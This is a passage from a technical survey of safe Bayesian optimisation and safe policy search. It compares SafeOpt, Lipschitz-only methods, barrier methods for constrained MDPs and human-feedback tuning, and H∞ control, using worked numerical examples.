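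For |x| in one dimension, the integrand behaves like ω^(2s + 1 − 4). The integral is finite only if the exponent is below −1, which means s < 1. So |x| has a finite norm under the Matérn-1/2 kernel but not under the Matérn-3/2 kernel. On the interval from −1 to 1, with ℓ = 1, its Matérn-1/2 norm is about 1.53.

With more parameters, a function such as |x_1| has a kink along a line or plane. Its transform still shrinks like 1/ω² in the direction across the kink, but the weight now grows like ω^(2s + d), so the condition becomes s < (3 − d)/2.

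| Kink | Matérn kernels with a finite norm |
|---|---|
| At a point, one parameter | s < 1 |
| Along a line, two parameters | s < 1/2 |
| Along a plane, three parameters | None |
| At an isolated tip, such as ‖x‖, any number of parameters | s < 1 |

Matérn-1/2 therefore fails in two or more dimensions, unless the function has kinks only at isolated points. The maximum of several smooth functions normally has a kink everywhere on the surface where the two largest are equal. If a car's largest deviation, as a function of three controller parameters, has such a kink, then the function's norm is infinite for every Matérn kernel.

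If the constraint's norm is infinite, β is infinite too, and a correct SafeOpt would certify nothing. If an engineer enters a finite B anyway, the program runs but its proof no longer applies. For example, suppose the constraint is c(x) = max(0, x) − 0.05, with L = 1, and the engineer has almost exact readings of −0.05 at −0.2, −0.1 and 0, and uses a squared-exponential kernel with ℓ = 1 and β = 3. From the reading at 0, SafeOpt correctly certifies everything up to 0.05. At the untried point 0.04, the model predicts −0.05 with a standard deviation of about 0.0009, but the true value is −0.01. If the next trial falls to the left of zero, the following update uses this prediction to certify points up to 0.087, where the constraint is violated by 0.037. This happens even though L is correct, because SafeOpt applies it to a predicted value instead of a measured one.

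Sui and colleagues note that on a finite grid the norm is finite for a universal kernel, one rich enough to approximate any continuous function. This is little help in choosing B, because the norm can grow quickly as the grid gets finer. For |x| and the Matérn-3/2 kernel, it grows by about 41% each time the grid spacing halves, and for the squared-exponential kernel it grows far faster. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) replaces the known bound with an over-estimate computed during the run and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe, but no estimate can bound the norm when it is infinite.

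Even when a kinked function fits the kernel, convergence can be slow. For Matérn-1/2 with one parameter, γ_t grows roughly like √t until the trials have saturated the grid. Since β² grows at least as fast as γ, the product β²γ grows at least roughly as fast as t, and the theorem's condition is met only very late.

When a maximum over time combines several constraints, keeping them separate avoids these kinks here too, but the engineer then needs a GP and a norm bound for each one.

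### Safety from the Lipschitz constant alone

Fiedler and colleagues removed the GP from the safety test. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), keeps SafeOpt's possible optima, expanders and choice of trial, but changes step 2. After a trial at x_t with reading y_t of the constraint, it adds only the points x with

y_t + E + L‖x − x_t‖ ≤ 0,

where E is a hard bound on the size of the noise. These points form the certified ball of the first section, already reduced for noise. The safe set is the union of these balls and the starting set.

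The proof uses the same induction as before, and its one step is short. For any point x that the trial adds,

c(x) ≤ c(x_t) + L‖x − x_t‖ ≤ y_t + E + L‖x − x_t‖ ≤ 0.

The first inequality is the Lipschitz condition and the second is the noise bound. Unlike SafeOpt's guarantee, this one holds for kinked constraints. It also lets the noise bound vary from point to point.

Suppose L = 10, E = 0.1, and a constraint equals −0.5 at x = 0.40 and rises at a rate of 5, so that the limit is at 0.50. If the readings happen to be exact, the trial at 0.40 certifies a radius of (0.5 − 0.1)/10 = 0.04. At the new edge, 0.44, the margin is 0.3, so a trial there certifies another 0.02 and moves the edge to 0.46. Further trials at the edge move it to 0.47 and then 0.475, in ever smaller steps towards 0.48, where the margin equals E and an exact reading certifies nothing more.

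In the kink example where SafeOpt failed, LoSBO certifies no point beyond 0.05 until it has a constraint measurement to the right of zero. The GP's confident prediction at 0.04 does not affect the safe set.

The method still uses the GP to choose which safe point to try next, so a poor kernel or a wrong β can waste trials but cannot cause an unsafe one. The engineer can adjust β during the run and refit the length-scale after every trial, whereas doing so in SafeOpt would undermine its proof.

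The drawback is that this method needs a hard bound E on the noise. No finite E is guaranteed to hold for sub-Gaussian noise, but with E = σ√(2 ln(2T/δ)), all T readings stay within the bound with probability at least 1 − δ. For 28 trials and δ = 0.01, E is about 4.2σ. If σ = 0.1, E is about 0.42, which would use up most of a margin of 0.5.

A true value just below the limit can also give a reading above it, which looks like a violation and might trigger an emergency stop. Doubling E prevents these false alarms but makes the safe set smaller.

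### What LoSBO gives up

LoSBO has no convergence theorem. SafeOpt's convergence proof relies on repeated measurements to narrow the confidence interval at an expander until either the safe set grows or the point stops being an expander. In LoSBO, a narrower interval does not enlarge the safe set, which can grow only through a single favourable reading.

Suppose E = 0.1 but the actual noise never exceeds 0.02. At a point with a true margin of 0.09, the highest possible reading is 0.11, which certifies a radius of 0.001. If the grid spacing is 0.01, LoSBO will never expand from there, however often it repeats the trial. A GP could average the readings and, with a valid β, eventually certify a radius close to 0.009. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that there are functions on which LoSBO fails to explore properly, though none appeared in their experiments.

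Those experiments used 100 random functions of one variable, with 10,000 runs on each and 20 trials per run. On a scale where 0% is the safety threshold and 100% the optimum, LoSBO with β = 2 reached about 91% on average. SafeOpt with the exact norm bound reached about 82%, and in 30% of its runs it could not start because its confidence intervals were too wide. The comparison favoured SafeOpt in one respect, since the functions came from the kernel's own RKHS. But the researchers computed L from the functions themselves, which an engineer could not do.

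### Several constraints

MCLoSBO, the algorithm of Menn and colleagues, extends LoSBO to several constraints, each with its own L_i and E_i. A point is safe if, for every constraint, it lies in a ball certified by some trial. The trial can be different for each constraint. For example, suppose trial A certifies a radius of 0.04 for the car's deviation but 0.017 for its yaw rate. A point 0.03 from A is safe if a trial B, 0.015 from that point, certifies a radius of 0.017 for the yaw rate.

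The published formula for the safe set needs a correction because it applies the latest reading to every point in the old safe set, not just to the point where the reading was taken. Suppose a constraint rises at the maximum rate L = 10 from −0.5 at x = 0.40. With E = 0.1, the first trial correctly certifies points up to 0.44. If the optimiser repeats the trial and again reads −0.5, the formula also puts a ball of radius 0.04 around 0.44 and so certifies 0.48, where the constraint equals +0.3. The proof covers only balls around measured points, so an implementation should store one ball per trial and constraint.

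The GPs for the car used Matérn-5/2 kernels, which cannot represent a kinked maximum. This does not affect MCLoSBO's safety, since the balls depend only on L_i, E_i and the readings.

MCLoSBO can also choose the next setting while a trial is still running. It temporarily uses the GP's prediction in place of the missing result, but builds the safe set only from completed trials. In simulations of the car, with 100 runs per version, this asynchronous version found better settings than SafeOpt-MC when tuning two or three parameters. The ordinary version did about as well as SafeOpt-MC. Neither algorithm violated a constraint, so the simulations do not show that either is safer.

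### Cones without a Gaussian process

LoSBO's certificate comes from control theory. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, trace it to set-membership identification, which keeps every function consistent with the data and the assumed bounds. Each reading y_k places a cone above and a cone below the unknown function, so that at any point

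max_k (y_k − E − L‖x − x_k‖) ≤ c(x) ≤ min_k (y_k + E + L‖x − x_k‖).

The upper bound is at most zero at exactly the points LoSBO would certify as safe. A set-membership method also uses such cones to choose which points to try, and it doesn't need a kernel.

*Safe global optimization of expensive noisy black-box functions in the δ-Lipschitz framework* (Sergeyev, Candelieri and colleagues, 2019) certifies safe points for functions of one variable. The method first expands the safe interval by trying its two ends, then searches inside it for the optimum. Both the underlying value and the noisy reading must respect the limit, so each step is (measured margin − 2E)/L.

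When a reading at the edge certifies nothing, the method repeats it, up to 15 times in the experiments. Because the noise has a hard bound E, the highest and lowest readings matter more than the average. If repeated readings of a margin range from 0.02 to 0.20 and E = 0.10, the true margin must lie between 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 and 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12. The method stops repeating when the readings span almost 2E, because the true value is then known almost exactly.

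Sergeyev and colleagues also prove a convergence result, which LoSBO lacks. The method eventually rules out every other local optimum if the best one within the certified interval beats the rest by more than 2E and readings can be repeated without limit. An engineer tuning one parameter can therefore have certain safety and a convergence guarantee, even for a function with kinks.

*SMGO-Δ* can use cones for any number of parameters. It draws its candidates from lines through earlier trials, so their number grows only linearly with the number of parameters. The method judges feasibility using a risk factor Δ between 0 and 1, where 1 selects the midpoint between the cones and 0 selects the pessimistic bound. It normally estimates L from its own data, but the paper states that Δ = 0 guarantees feasibility if the engineer instead supplies valid constants, along with a feasible starting point.

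As written, the exploration rule can select a candidate that the cones do not certify as safe, because it gives every candidate a bonus that grows without limit with the candidate's age. The bonus is meant to ensure that the search eventually reaches every region. A safe implementation must remove uncertified candidates from the list, but doing so also removes the basis of the convergence proof.

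### More than a few parameters

SafeOpt and LoSBO compare all the points on a grid. With 100 values per parameter, three parameters give a million points, and the search for expanders may have to check each safe point against each uncertified one. The variant without L is even slower, because it must refit the GP with an imagined reading for each possible expander. *Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (Zagorowska, Balta and colleagues, 2022) replaces the grid with a series of optimisation problems and solves them by pattern search, a relative of mesh adaptive direct search. These searches run on the model, so they need no extra trials.

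LoS-GP-UCB, also by Fiedler and colleagues, drops LoSBO's expanders and looks for the safe point with the lowest value of μ_t(x) − β_tσ_t(x). Because LoSBO's safe set is a union of balls, the algorithm can run a local search from several starting points in each ball. The safety proof is unchanged. On functions of one variable, it did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than SafeOpt with a valid norm bound. The researchers also ran it on test functions with six and ten parameters.

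LineBO, which Johannes Kirschner and colleagues introduced in 2019, runs a one-dimensional Bayesian search along a line through the best point so far, then repeats the search along a new line through the new best point. The safe version applies SafeOpt to each line. A grid of 100 points per line is enough whether there are three parameters or thirty. The GP still covers all the parameters, so results from earlier lines remain useful.

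Kinks make the choice of lines important. In the two-parameter example where polling along the axes fails, searching lines along the axes also finds no improvement, and only about one random line in five contains a better point. LineBO has trouble at the edge of the safe region for a similar reason, as seen in the comparison with LB-SGD.

Local Bayesian methods restrict the GP to a small region around the current iterate, and some use it to estimate a gradient there. The GP has a gradient only if its kernel is smooth enough, which for Matérn kernels means s > 1. A function with a kink along a line or plane has a finite norm only for s < 1 at best. No Matérn kernel meets both conditions, so the estimated gradient of such a function has no valid error bound. An engineer can still use the estimate to choose a direction, as long as Lipschitz balls certify each trial.

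### Surrogate or barrier

Berkenkamp and colleagues object to gradient-based policy search because it tries many nearly identical settings to estimate each gradient and then ends in a local optimum. A surrogate avoids both problems when there are few parameters. It lets the search cross a region of worse but safe settings to reach a better one, which a barrier method would not do.

Which method needs fewer trials depends on the number of parameters. Suppose L = 10, σ = 0.1 and every point has a margin of 0.5. Ignoring the allowance for noise, each trial then certifies a ball of radius 0.05. The table shows the smallest number of these balls whose total volume matches that of the full range, and the number of measurements a gradient method needs to travel a distance of 0.5. The gradient method takes steps of half the ball's radius and estimates each gradient to within about L/2.

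| Parameters | Certifying the whole range | Following a gradient for 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 200 |
| 3 | about 1,900 | about 1,600 |
| 6 | about 12 million | about 6,200 |

These figures are rough. A surrogate method does not have to certify the whole range, because it uses the GP to choose trials in promising parts, and the car study used only 28 laps. A gradient method often needs fewer directions than the variance bound suggests. But the number of trials needed to cover the region grows exponentially with the number of parameters, d, while the number needed for a gradient method grows only like d², so a surrogate method cannot search the whole reachable region once there are more than a few parameters.

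For kinked constraints, ZeLoBa's safeguarded steps and LoSBO's safe set use the same certified balls and depend on the same constant L. LoSBO or MCLoSBO is the better choice when there are up to about three parameters and only a few trials are feasible. A barrier method is more practical for problems with many parameters where many trials can be run, as in a simulator.

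## Proving safety and convergence for policy search

The methods so far treat the objective and constraints as arbitrary functions of the policy's parameters. In policy search, these functions come from a system that moves from state to state. This structure can supply a smoothness constant that the engineer would otherwise have to guess, and in some problems it ensures that a local search ends at a global optimum. The strength of a safety proof depends on whether the constraints limit every run or only the average over many runs.

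### Limits on the average run and on every run

A Markov decision process is a model of repeated decisions. At each step t, the policy picks an action a_t in the current state s_t, and the next state depends only on s_t, a_t and chance. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds limits on further costs:

minimise f(θ) = E[Σ γ^t g_0(s_t, a_t)] subject to c_i(θ) = E[Σ γ^t g_i(s_t, a_t)] ≤ 0.

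Here θ lists the policy's parameters, γ is the discount factor, g_0 is the cost to reduce, and the g_i are the constraint costs, which can be negative. E averages over the starting state, the policy's random choices and the system's random responses.

A policy that meets such a limit can still produce a harmful run. Suppose a crash causes 50 units of damage and the expected damage per run must stay below 1. A policy that crashes in 1% of runs has an expected damage of 0.5, so it is feasible with a margin of 0.5. Over 28 runs, the chance of at least one crash is about 25%. The algorithms below use hundreds or thousands of runs for each optimisation step, so crashes are almost certain even if every policy they run is feasible. Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, damage at time step 500 counts for less than 1% of the same damage at the start.

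Tightening the limit helps only up to a point. To keep the chance of any crash in 10,000 runs below 1%, the policy must crash in at most about one run in a million, and 10,000 runs are too few to measure a probability that small.

The stricter alternative limits every state in every run. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) requires h(s_t) ≤ 0 at every step, under every policy tried during training. For a deterministic system and policy, this is an ordinary constraint c(θ) ≤ 0, where c(θ) = max_t h(s_t), like the limit on the car's largest deviation from its path.

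Yang and colleagues also assume that nobody can end a run just before a violation. A car travelling at 20 m/s with brakes that slow it by 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop. If it is 10 m from a wall, it has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. They therefore confine exploration to a feasible zone, a set of state-action pairs that satisfy the limit and always lead to a state where at least one action keeps the system in the zone. To allow for errors in the model of the system, this condition must hold for every next state that is possible under the model.

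Random policies are poorly suited to limits that must hold on every run. A softmax policy, which picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(θ_{s,a}), gives every action a positive probability. If the policy visits a state where one action leads to damage, it will eventually take that action. This randomness also makes the expected cost smooth.

### When a policy's cost is smooth

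Consider a single decision between an action that costs 1 and one that costs nothing. A softmax policy with one parameter θ takes the costly action with probability

p(θ) = 1/(1 + e^θ),

which is also its expected cost. This is a smooth S-shaped curve. A deterministic policy that takes the free action whenever θ > 0 has a cost that jumps from 1 to 0 at θ = 0.

The same holds over long runs. In Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, the logarithm of each action's probability has a gradient of length at most M_g and second derivatives bounded by M_h. If the cost per step is at most 1 in size, the expected total cost is then M-smooth with

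M = (M_g² + M_h)/(1 − γ)².

For a softmax policy with one parameter per state and action, M_g² is at most 2 and M_h is at most 1/2. This gives M = 111 for γ = 0.85 and M = 25,000 for γ = 0.99. The bound holds however abruptly the system reacts, because a small change in θ only slightly changes the probability of each trajectory. An engineer who writes the policy can therefore calculate M without running a trial and use it to construct quadratic bounds on the constraints.

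The constant grows as the policy becomes less random. If a policy draws its action from a normal distribution with standard deviation s and θ shifts the mean, M_h is 1/s², which is 100 for s = 0.1 and 10,000 for s = 0.01. A deterministic policy has no finite M, which is consistent with the fractal landscapes that deterministic controllers can produce.

Worst-case costs reintroduce kinks, even for random policies in finite problems. In a robust CMDP, the transition probabilities are uncertain, and each cost is the largest that any plausible set of probabilities could produce. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) proves that these costs are weakly convex, and that the maximum of the differences between each cost and its limit is too. A function of θ is weakly convex if adding a large enough multiple of the squared length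 of θ makes it convex. For example, |x| − x² is weakly convex, but −|x| is not, because it still has a peak at zero after adding any multiple of x².

Weak convexity helps prove convergence but not safety. It implies that a cost lies above a certain downward-opening parabola, which limits how fast the cost can fall. To certify a trial as safe, the engineer needs a limit on how fast the cost can rise, which still requires a Lipschitz constant.

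### From a stationary policy to the best policy

The expected cost of a policy is usually a non-convex function of θ, and for non-convex problems LB-SGD guarantees only an approximate KKT point. Gradient dominance can turn this into a global guarantee. A function is gradient dominated if its excess over the global minimum is at most a constant times the length of its gradient, so a point with a small gradient is nearly optimal.

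In the single-decision example, the excess cost is p and the slope has size p(1 − p), so their ratio is 1/(1 − p), or 1 + e^(−θ). The ratio is 2 at θ = 0, 8.4 at θ = −2, and about 22,000 at θ = −10. When the policy almost always takes the costly action, the objective is nearly flat even though the policy is far from optimal. Gradient dominance therefore holds with a useful constant only if θ stays away from large negative values.

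Ni and Kamgarpour apply LB-SGD to CMDPs and prove gradient dominance for the log barrier. Besides the bounds M_g and M_h, they make four assumptions:

- The engineer knows a starting policy with a positive margin on every constraint.
- Wherever some margins are small, a single direction increases all of them at a rate of at least ℓ. This rules out narrow corridors.
- The Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities, has no non-zero eigenvalue below some μ_F > 0.
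- The family of policies is rich enough. A quantity called the transfer error measures any shortfall, and it is zero for a softmax policy with one parameter per state and action.

The proof compares the current policy with the best one. An action's advantage is how much it lowers the expected total cost compared with the current policy's usual choice in that state. The current policy's excess cost equals the average advantage of the best policy's actions, over the states that the best policy visits, divided by 1 − γ. If the transfer error is zero, each advantage is, up to sign, the inner product of the gradient of the action's log-probability with (1 − γ)F⁻¹∇f. Each gradient has length at most M_g, and F⁻¹ increases the length of ∇f by a factor of at most 1/μ_F. The factors of 1 − γ cancel, so the excess cost is at most (M_g/μ_F)‖∇f‖.

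To include the constraints, the same argument is applied to f plus each c_i times its barrier multiplier, η divided by the margin. The gradient of this sum is the gradient of the barrier function B. At the current policy, each multiplier times its constraint value equals −η, and at the best policy the product is at most zero. With m constraints, this gives

f(θ) − f* ≤ mη + (M_g/μ_F)‖∇B(θ)‖,

where f* is the lowest cost of any feasible policy. A positive transfer error adds a further term. (The published formula has M_h in place of M_g, but the argument requires M_g, which is also what Chen and colleagues use in their later version.)

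Gradient dominance also speeds up convergence. LB-SGD needs about 1/η³ steps just to reach a KKT point, but under gradient dominance each step removes a fraction, proportional to η², of the remaining excess, so about 1/η² steps are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. Each step takes about 1/η⁴ runs, mostly to measure small margins accurately, so finding a policy within about ε of the best takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ runs in total. At ε = 0.1 that is a million runs, ignoring constants.

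This count has no factor for the number of parameters because the algorithm estimates the gradient without perturbing θ. It runs the current policy and weights each cost by the gradients of the log-probabilities of the actions that came before it. The engineer wrote the policy and so knows those gradients, which means this is not strictly black-box optimisation. Because the algorithm does not perturb θ, the iterates are the only policies it runs.

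Even when ℓ is as large as it can be, the bound includes a constant factor of (1 − γ)^(−10), which is 10 billion for γ = 0.9. If ℓ is smaller than the Lipschitz constant L, the count also grows like (L/ℓ)^(6m). To show how much safety adds to the count, Ni and Kamgarpour compare theirs with the 1/ε⁴ of a leading method that only keeps the average violation over the whole run at zero. At ε = 0.1, the difference is a factor of 100. In their gridworld experiments, two competing methods also stayed safe, but only after the researchers tuned the step sizes by hand, whereas LB-SGD computed its own.

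The Fisher assumption is the most doubtful. In the single-decision example, F equals p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at θ = 0 and 0.0066 at θ = 5. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that softmax policies, including those based on neural networks, violate the assumption as they approach a deterministic policy. The best policy in this example is deterministic, so the assumption fails as the policy approaches the optimum. Ni and Kamgarpour suggest restricting θ to a bounded set, but their published algorithm has no step that enforces this. With θ between −5 and 5, the best remaining policy still takes the costly action 0.7% of the time. Normally distributed policies over continuous actions can satisfy the assumption, but they cannot guarantee that every run is safe.

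### Learning safely from human judgements

ZO-LBPG, the barrier method of Chen and colleagues, addresses a harder version of this problem, in which nobody observes the costs. The only feedback is human judges' binary judgments of which of two responses is more helpful, which is more harmless, and whether a single response is harmless enough.

The method turns the judges' answers into numbers by assuming a known link between those answers and a response's hidden score. The link is usually the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of a yes is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is how far the response's harmlessness score exceeds the threshold. If 73% of judges say yes, x is about 1. Each iteration has three parts.

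First, the current policy produces N_c responses, and M_c judges assess each one. The algorithm converts each response's share of yes answers to a score, averages the scores and subtracts a confidence width w to get the certified margin.

Next, the algorithm draws N random directions, perturbs the policy a small distance along each and asks judges to compare the perturbed policy's response with the original policy's. Both policies use the same random numbers, so their responses are identical until they first choose different actions. The smaller the perturbation, the more often the two responses match completely. This is two-point feedback with respect to the policy's own randomness, but the judges' answers still contain fresh noise. Earlier methods of this kind used one shared direction per iteration, which is accurate on average over many iterations but cannot certify any particular step.

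Finally, the algorithm takes a barrier step. It limits the step's length using LB-SGD's rule with upper confidence bounds on the constraint slopes, so that no margin falls by more than half.

The safety theorem states that, with high probability, every margin of every iterate stays above a constant multiple of η throughout the run, and the margins of the perturbed policies are at least half that bound. As in LB-SGD, the constant shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints. For three constraints, it is at most about 0.00001.

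To come within about ε of the best policy, the method needs of order

1/ε⁶ + d³/ε⁵ runs and 1/ε⁸ + d⁵/ε⁷ answers.

Chen and colleagues describe the leading terms as independent of the number of parameters d. These terms dominate as ε goes to zero, but the other terms are larger at any realistic accuracy. With 18 parameters and ε = 0.1, the first term for the number of runs is one million and the second is about 580 million. The first term is larger only when ε is below 1/d³, or about 0.0002.

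### What the ZO-LBPG experiments tested

The first experiment used a synthetic problem with 6 states, 3 actions and 3 constraints, which gives a softmax policy 18 parameters. The discount factor was 0.85, and the baseline was a primal-dual method. Both methods started from a policy that picks actions uniformly, with margins of 0.52, 0.40 and 0.26 and a reward 1.44 below the best feasible value. They ran for 2,000 iterations with ten random seeds.

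| Method | Noise | Infeasible iterates | Worst margin of any policy run | Final reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | Low | 0% | 0.052 | 0.58 |
| ZO-LBPG | High | 0% | 0.048 | 0.93 |
| Primal-dual | Low | 66.6% | −0.192 | 0.08 |
| Primal-dual | High | 68.9% | −0.242 | 0.18 |

ZO-LBPG stayed safe but closed only 60% of the initial gap with low noise and 35% with high noise. Doubling the number of directions cut the low-noise gap from 0.58 to 0.48, so uncertainty about the gradients causes much of the shortfall. The primal-dual method satisfied the constraints on average, as its theory guarantees, with an average margin close to zero in the second half of training.

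The theorem does not cover these runs. Its confidence width is

w = γ^H/(1 − γ) + D₂/(8M_c) + (1/(1 − γ) + D₁)·√(2κ/N_c),

where H is the length of a run, D₁ and D₂ bound the first and second derivatives of the inverse link, and κ is a logarithmic term set by the permitted failure probability. The inverse link is extremely steep where almost all judges agree, so D₁ is about 790 and D₂ about 620,000. In the low-noise setting, with runs of 40 steps, 64 judges per response and 2,048 responses, the three terms are 0.01, about 1,200 and about 60. No margin in this problem can exceed 6.7. With this width, every certified margin would have been negative and the algorithm could not have taken a single step. Bringing each of the last two terms below 0.1 would take about 770,000 judges for each of some 740 million responses.

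According to the appendix, the researchers instead used 2.5 times the standard error of the measured scores, plus 0.01. This is a sensible statistical estimate, but the safety proof does not apply to it. They also set M to 0.5, five times the largest curvature they measured along the runs, whereas the formula for softmax policies gives 111. An engineer could not take such measurements before the first trial. The clean record is therefore evidence that the method works with realistic constants on a small problem, but it does not test the theorem.

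In the second experiment, the researchers adapted Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model of about 3 billion parameters, by training only 8 new parameters that shift its internal activations. They chose the directions of these shifts in advance from examples of safe, unsafe and helpful responses. Two scoring models simulated the judges. Over 300 iterations and three seeds, ZO-LBPG raised average helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74, while the constraint margin fell from 0.89 to about 0.17. The primal-dual method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its iterates had a negative estimated margin. Its feasible iterates alone averaged 2.86, still higher than ZO-LBPG.

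The smallest estimated margin of any ZO-LBPG iterate was 0.025, with a standard error of about 0.05. Alone, that estimate would not rule out a violation. But it was the lowest of some 900 estimates, and with true margins near 0.17, chance alone would produce one about that low. The evidence on the perturbed policies is weaker because each produced only one response, so the researchers could estimate only their average margin at each iteration.

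### H∞ control, where kinks do not prevent a global optimum

Among non-smooth problems in policy search, H∞ control has the strongest theory. The system is linear, with s_{t+1} = As_t + Bu_t + w_t, where s_t is the state, u_t the control and w_t a disturbance. The controller sets u_t = −Ks_t, where K is a matrix of gains. The aim is to minimise J(K), the square root of the largest total of s_tᵀQs_t + u_tᵀRu_t over time that any disturbance of total energy 1 can cause. The matrices Q and R weight the state and the control.

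A system with one state shows the main features. Suppose s_{t+1} = 1.2s_t + u_t + w_t, so that the state grows by 20% per step if left alone, and Q = R = 1. With u_t = −ks_t, each step multiplies the state by 1.2 − k. The system is stable if k lies between 0.2 and 2.2, and

J(k) = √(1 + k²)/(1 − |1.2 − k|).

The worst disturbance pushes steadily in one direction when k is below 1.2 and alternates when k is above it. At k = 1.2 the cost's slope jumps from −0.79 to 2.33, so the best controller is exactly at the kink, with a cost of 1.56. Systems with several states have a second source of kinks, because the largest amplification at a given frequency is itself a maximum over directions.

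Stability is an implicit constraint because an unstable controller has an infinite cost. The cost also rises without limit as a stable controller approaches instability. In the example, J is 20.6 at k = 0.25 and 102 at k = 0.21. The cost therefore acts as a barrier, and an algorithm that takes short enough steps and never increases J will never try an unstable controller.

A limit on J also holds for every run, unlike a limit on an expected cost. Since s_t² is one term in the total, the size of the state never exceeds J(k) under any disturbance of energy at most 1. This bound is 1.56 for k = 1.2 and 20.6 for k = 0.25.

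The cost J is not convex, and the set of stabilising matrices K need not be. *Global Convergence of Direct Policy Search for State-Feedback H∞ Robust Control* (Guo and Hu, 2022) nevertheless proves that every Clarke stationary point is a global minimum. The proof uses a change of variables, long known to control theorists, that adds an auxiliary matrix and turns the condition J(K) ≤ γ (where γ is now a target cost) into a convex one. In the new variables, a straight line joins any controller to the best one, and the cost a fraction t of the way along it is at most (1 − t)J(K) + tJ*, where J* is the lowest cost. Translated back to K, the line becomes a curve along which the cost initially falls at a rate of at least J(K) − J*, so every controller that is not optimal has a downhill direction.

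The proof also requires J to be subdifferentially regular, because a Clarke stationary point can otherwise have downhill directions, as the maximum of −|x| does. Regularity excludes kinks of that type, so no direction leads downhill from a stationary point, and a stationary controller must be optimal.

Guo and Hu find it with Goldstein's method, which takes a step of length r opposite the shortest average gradient within distance r. Each step lowers J by at least r times the length of that average. Every controller with a cost no higher than the starting one is at least some distance Δ₀ from instability, so if r is less than Δ₀, the controllers reached by each step and those sampled around them are all stable. In the example, starting at k = 0.25 gives Δ₀ = 0.05, but an engineer who does not know the system would not know this value.

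If r shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the step number, J converges to its minimum, but the proof gives no convergence rate. With a fixed r, the method finds a Goldstein (r, ε)-stationary controller within (J(K_0) − J*)/(rε) steps, but such a controller can be far from optimal.

### H∞ control from measured costs alone

Engineers often want a controller that uses only some measurements of the state, such as a PID controller, which acts on an error, its integral and its rate of change. For such controllers, the change of variables no longer makes the problem convex. Guo, Keivan and colleagues (2023) analysed Lin and colleagues' central-difference method for this case in *Complexity of Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Structured H∞ Control*.

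Feasibility is harder to prove than before because this method lowers the smoothed cost rather than J. The smoothed cost does not grow without limit near instability, so it is not a barrier. The proof therefore uses a smoothing radius and steps small enough that, with a certain probability, J stays below 50 times its starting value at the iterates and below 100 times that value at the sampled points.

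The theorem can guarantee at most a 94% probability that all the controllers are stabilising. With the number of steps that gives the best guarantee of success, the method finds a stationary point with a probability of at least about 74%, and all its controllers are stabilising with a probability of at least about 91%. These guarantees are too weak for hardware, because a failed run can be repeated in simulation but may cause an accident on a robot.

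When the system's equations are unknown, J must also be estimated from experiments. To find the worst disturbance, the method applies a disturbance, reverses the system's response in time, uses the reversed response as the next disturbance, and repeats. Allowing for errors in these estimates raises the count from d^(3/2)/(rε⁴) cost evaluations to d^(7/2)/(r³ε⁸) samples from the system.

In tests on four standard benchmarks, the method did far better than expected from these counts. With exact costs, its results were within 0.3% of the better result from two established packages that use the system's equations on three of the problems, and within about 1.5% on the fourth. The largest problem had 40 states, but its controller had only four parameters.

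Later work extends the global results. *On the Global Optimality of Direct Policy Search* (2023) covers output-feedback controllers that keep an internal state. *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part II* (2024) generalises the change of variables to a family of control problems. For the output-feedback case, Soleymani and Jaillet add a bisection method that narrows down the lowest achievable cost and then recovers a stabilising controller whose cost is within ε of it.

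*Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings* (Wang and Tang, 2026) gives the first bound on the number of cost evaluations needed to get within ε of the global optimum when the controller sees the full state. The algorithm repeatedly minimises J(K) + q‖K − K_prev‖², where K_prev is the previous solution. Since J is weakly convex, a large enough q makes each subproblem convex within the region that matters. The algorithm solves the subproblems using central differences and step sizes of 3/(q(t + t₀)), where t counts the steps.

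The offset t₀ keeps the early steps short. For ten parameters and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem on a single subproblem sets t₀ to about 3,300. The proof shows that the iterates stay within a ball around the subproblem's solution and that this ball contains only stable controllers. This avoids having to show that the cost falls at every step, which is hard with random directions and kinks. The engineer can make the probability that every trial is stable as high as they like.

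The table gives the counts for ten parameters with r = ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Result | Information used | Target | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo, Keivan and colleagues | Exact costs | Goldstein stationary | 3 million |
| Guo, Keivan and colleagues | Estimated costs | Goldstein stationary | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Wang and Tang | Exact costs | Within ε of the global optimum | 10,000 |

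The count of 10,000, or d/ε³, holds only if the costs are exact, and Wang and Tang leave noise to future work. Their theorem guarantees safety only in the sense that every controller tried is stable, even if it amplifies disturbances far more than the first one did. Their constants therefore have to hold wherever J is below 24 times its starting bound. If the machine must also keep its state within given limits, the engineer has to impose an explicit limit on J.

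### Reaching separate safe regions with a backup policy

Guo, Keivan and colleagues note that the stabilising settings for controllers that use only some measurements can form several separate regions. Every method above stays in the region where it starts, because it runs each trial to the end with a single setting.

GoSafe, which Dominik Baumann and colleagues introduced in 2021, allows the controller to change during a run. It first explores the known safe region as SafeOpt does, and learns from which states its safe settings can keep the system within its limits. When further exploration there would yield little, it tries a setting from outside the region. It monitors the state throughout the run and switches to a setting already known to be safe if the state is about to leave the set from which such a setting can recover. If the run finishes without a switch, the new setting is safe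 and becomes the starting point for exploring another region. Otherwise the algorithm records the setting as a failure, though the system has still stayed within its limits.

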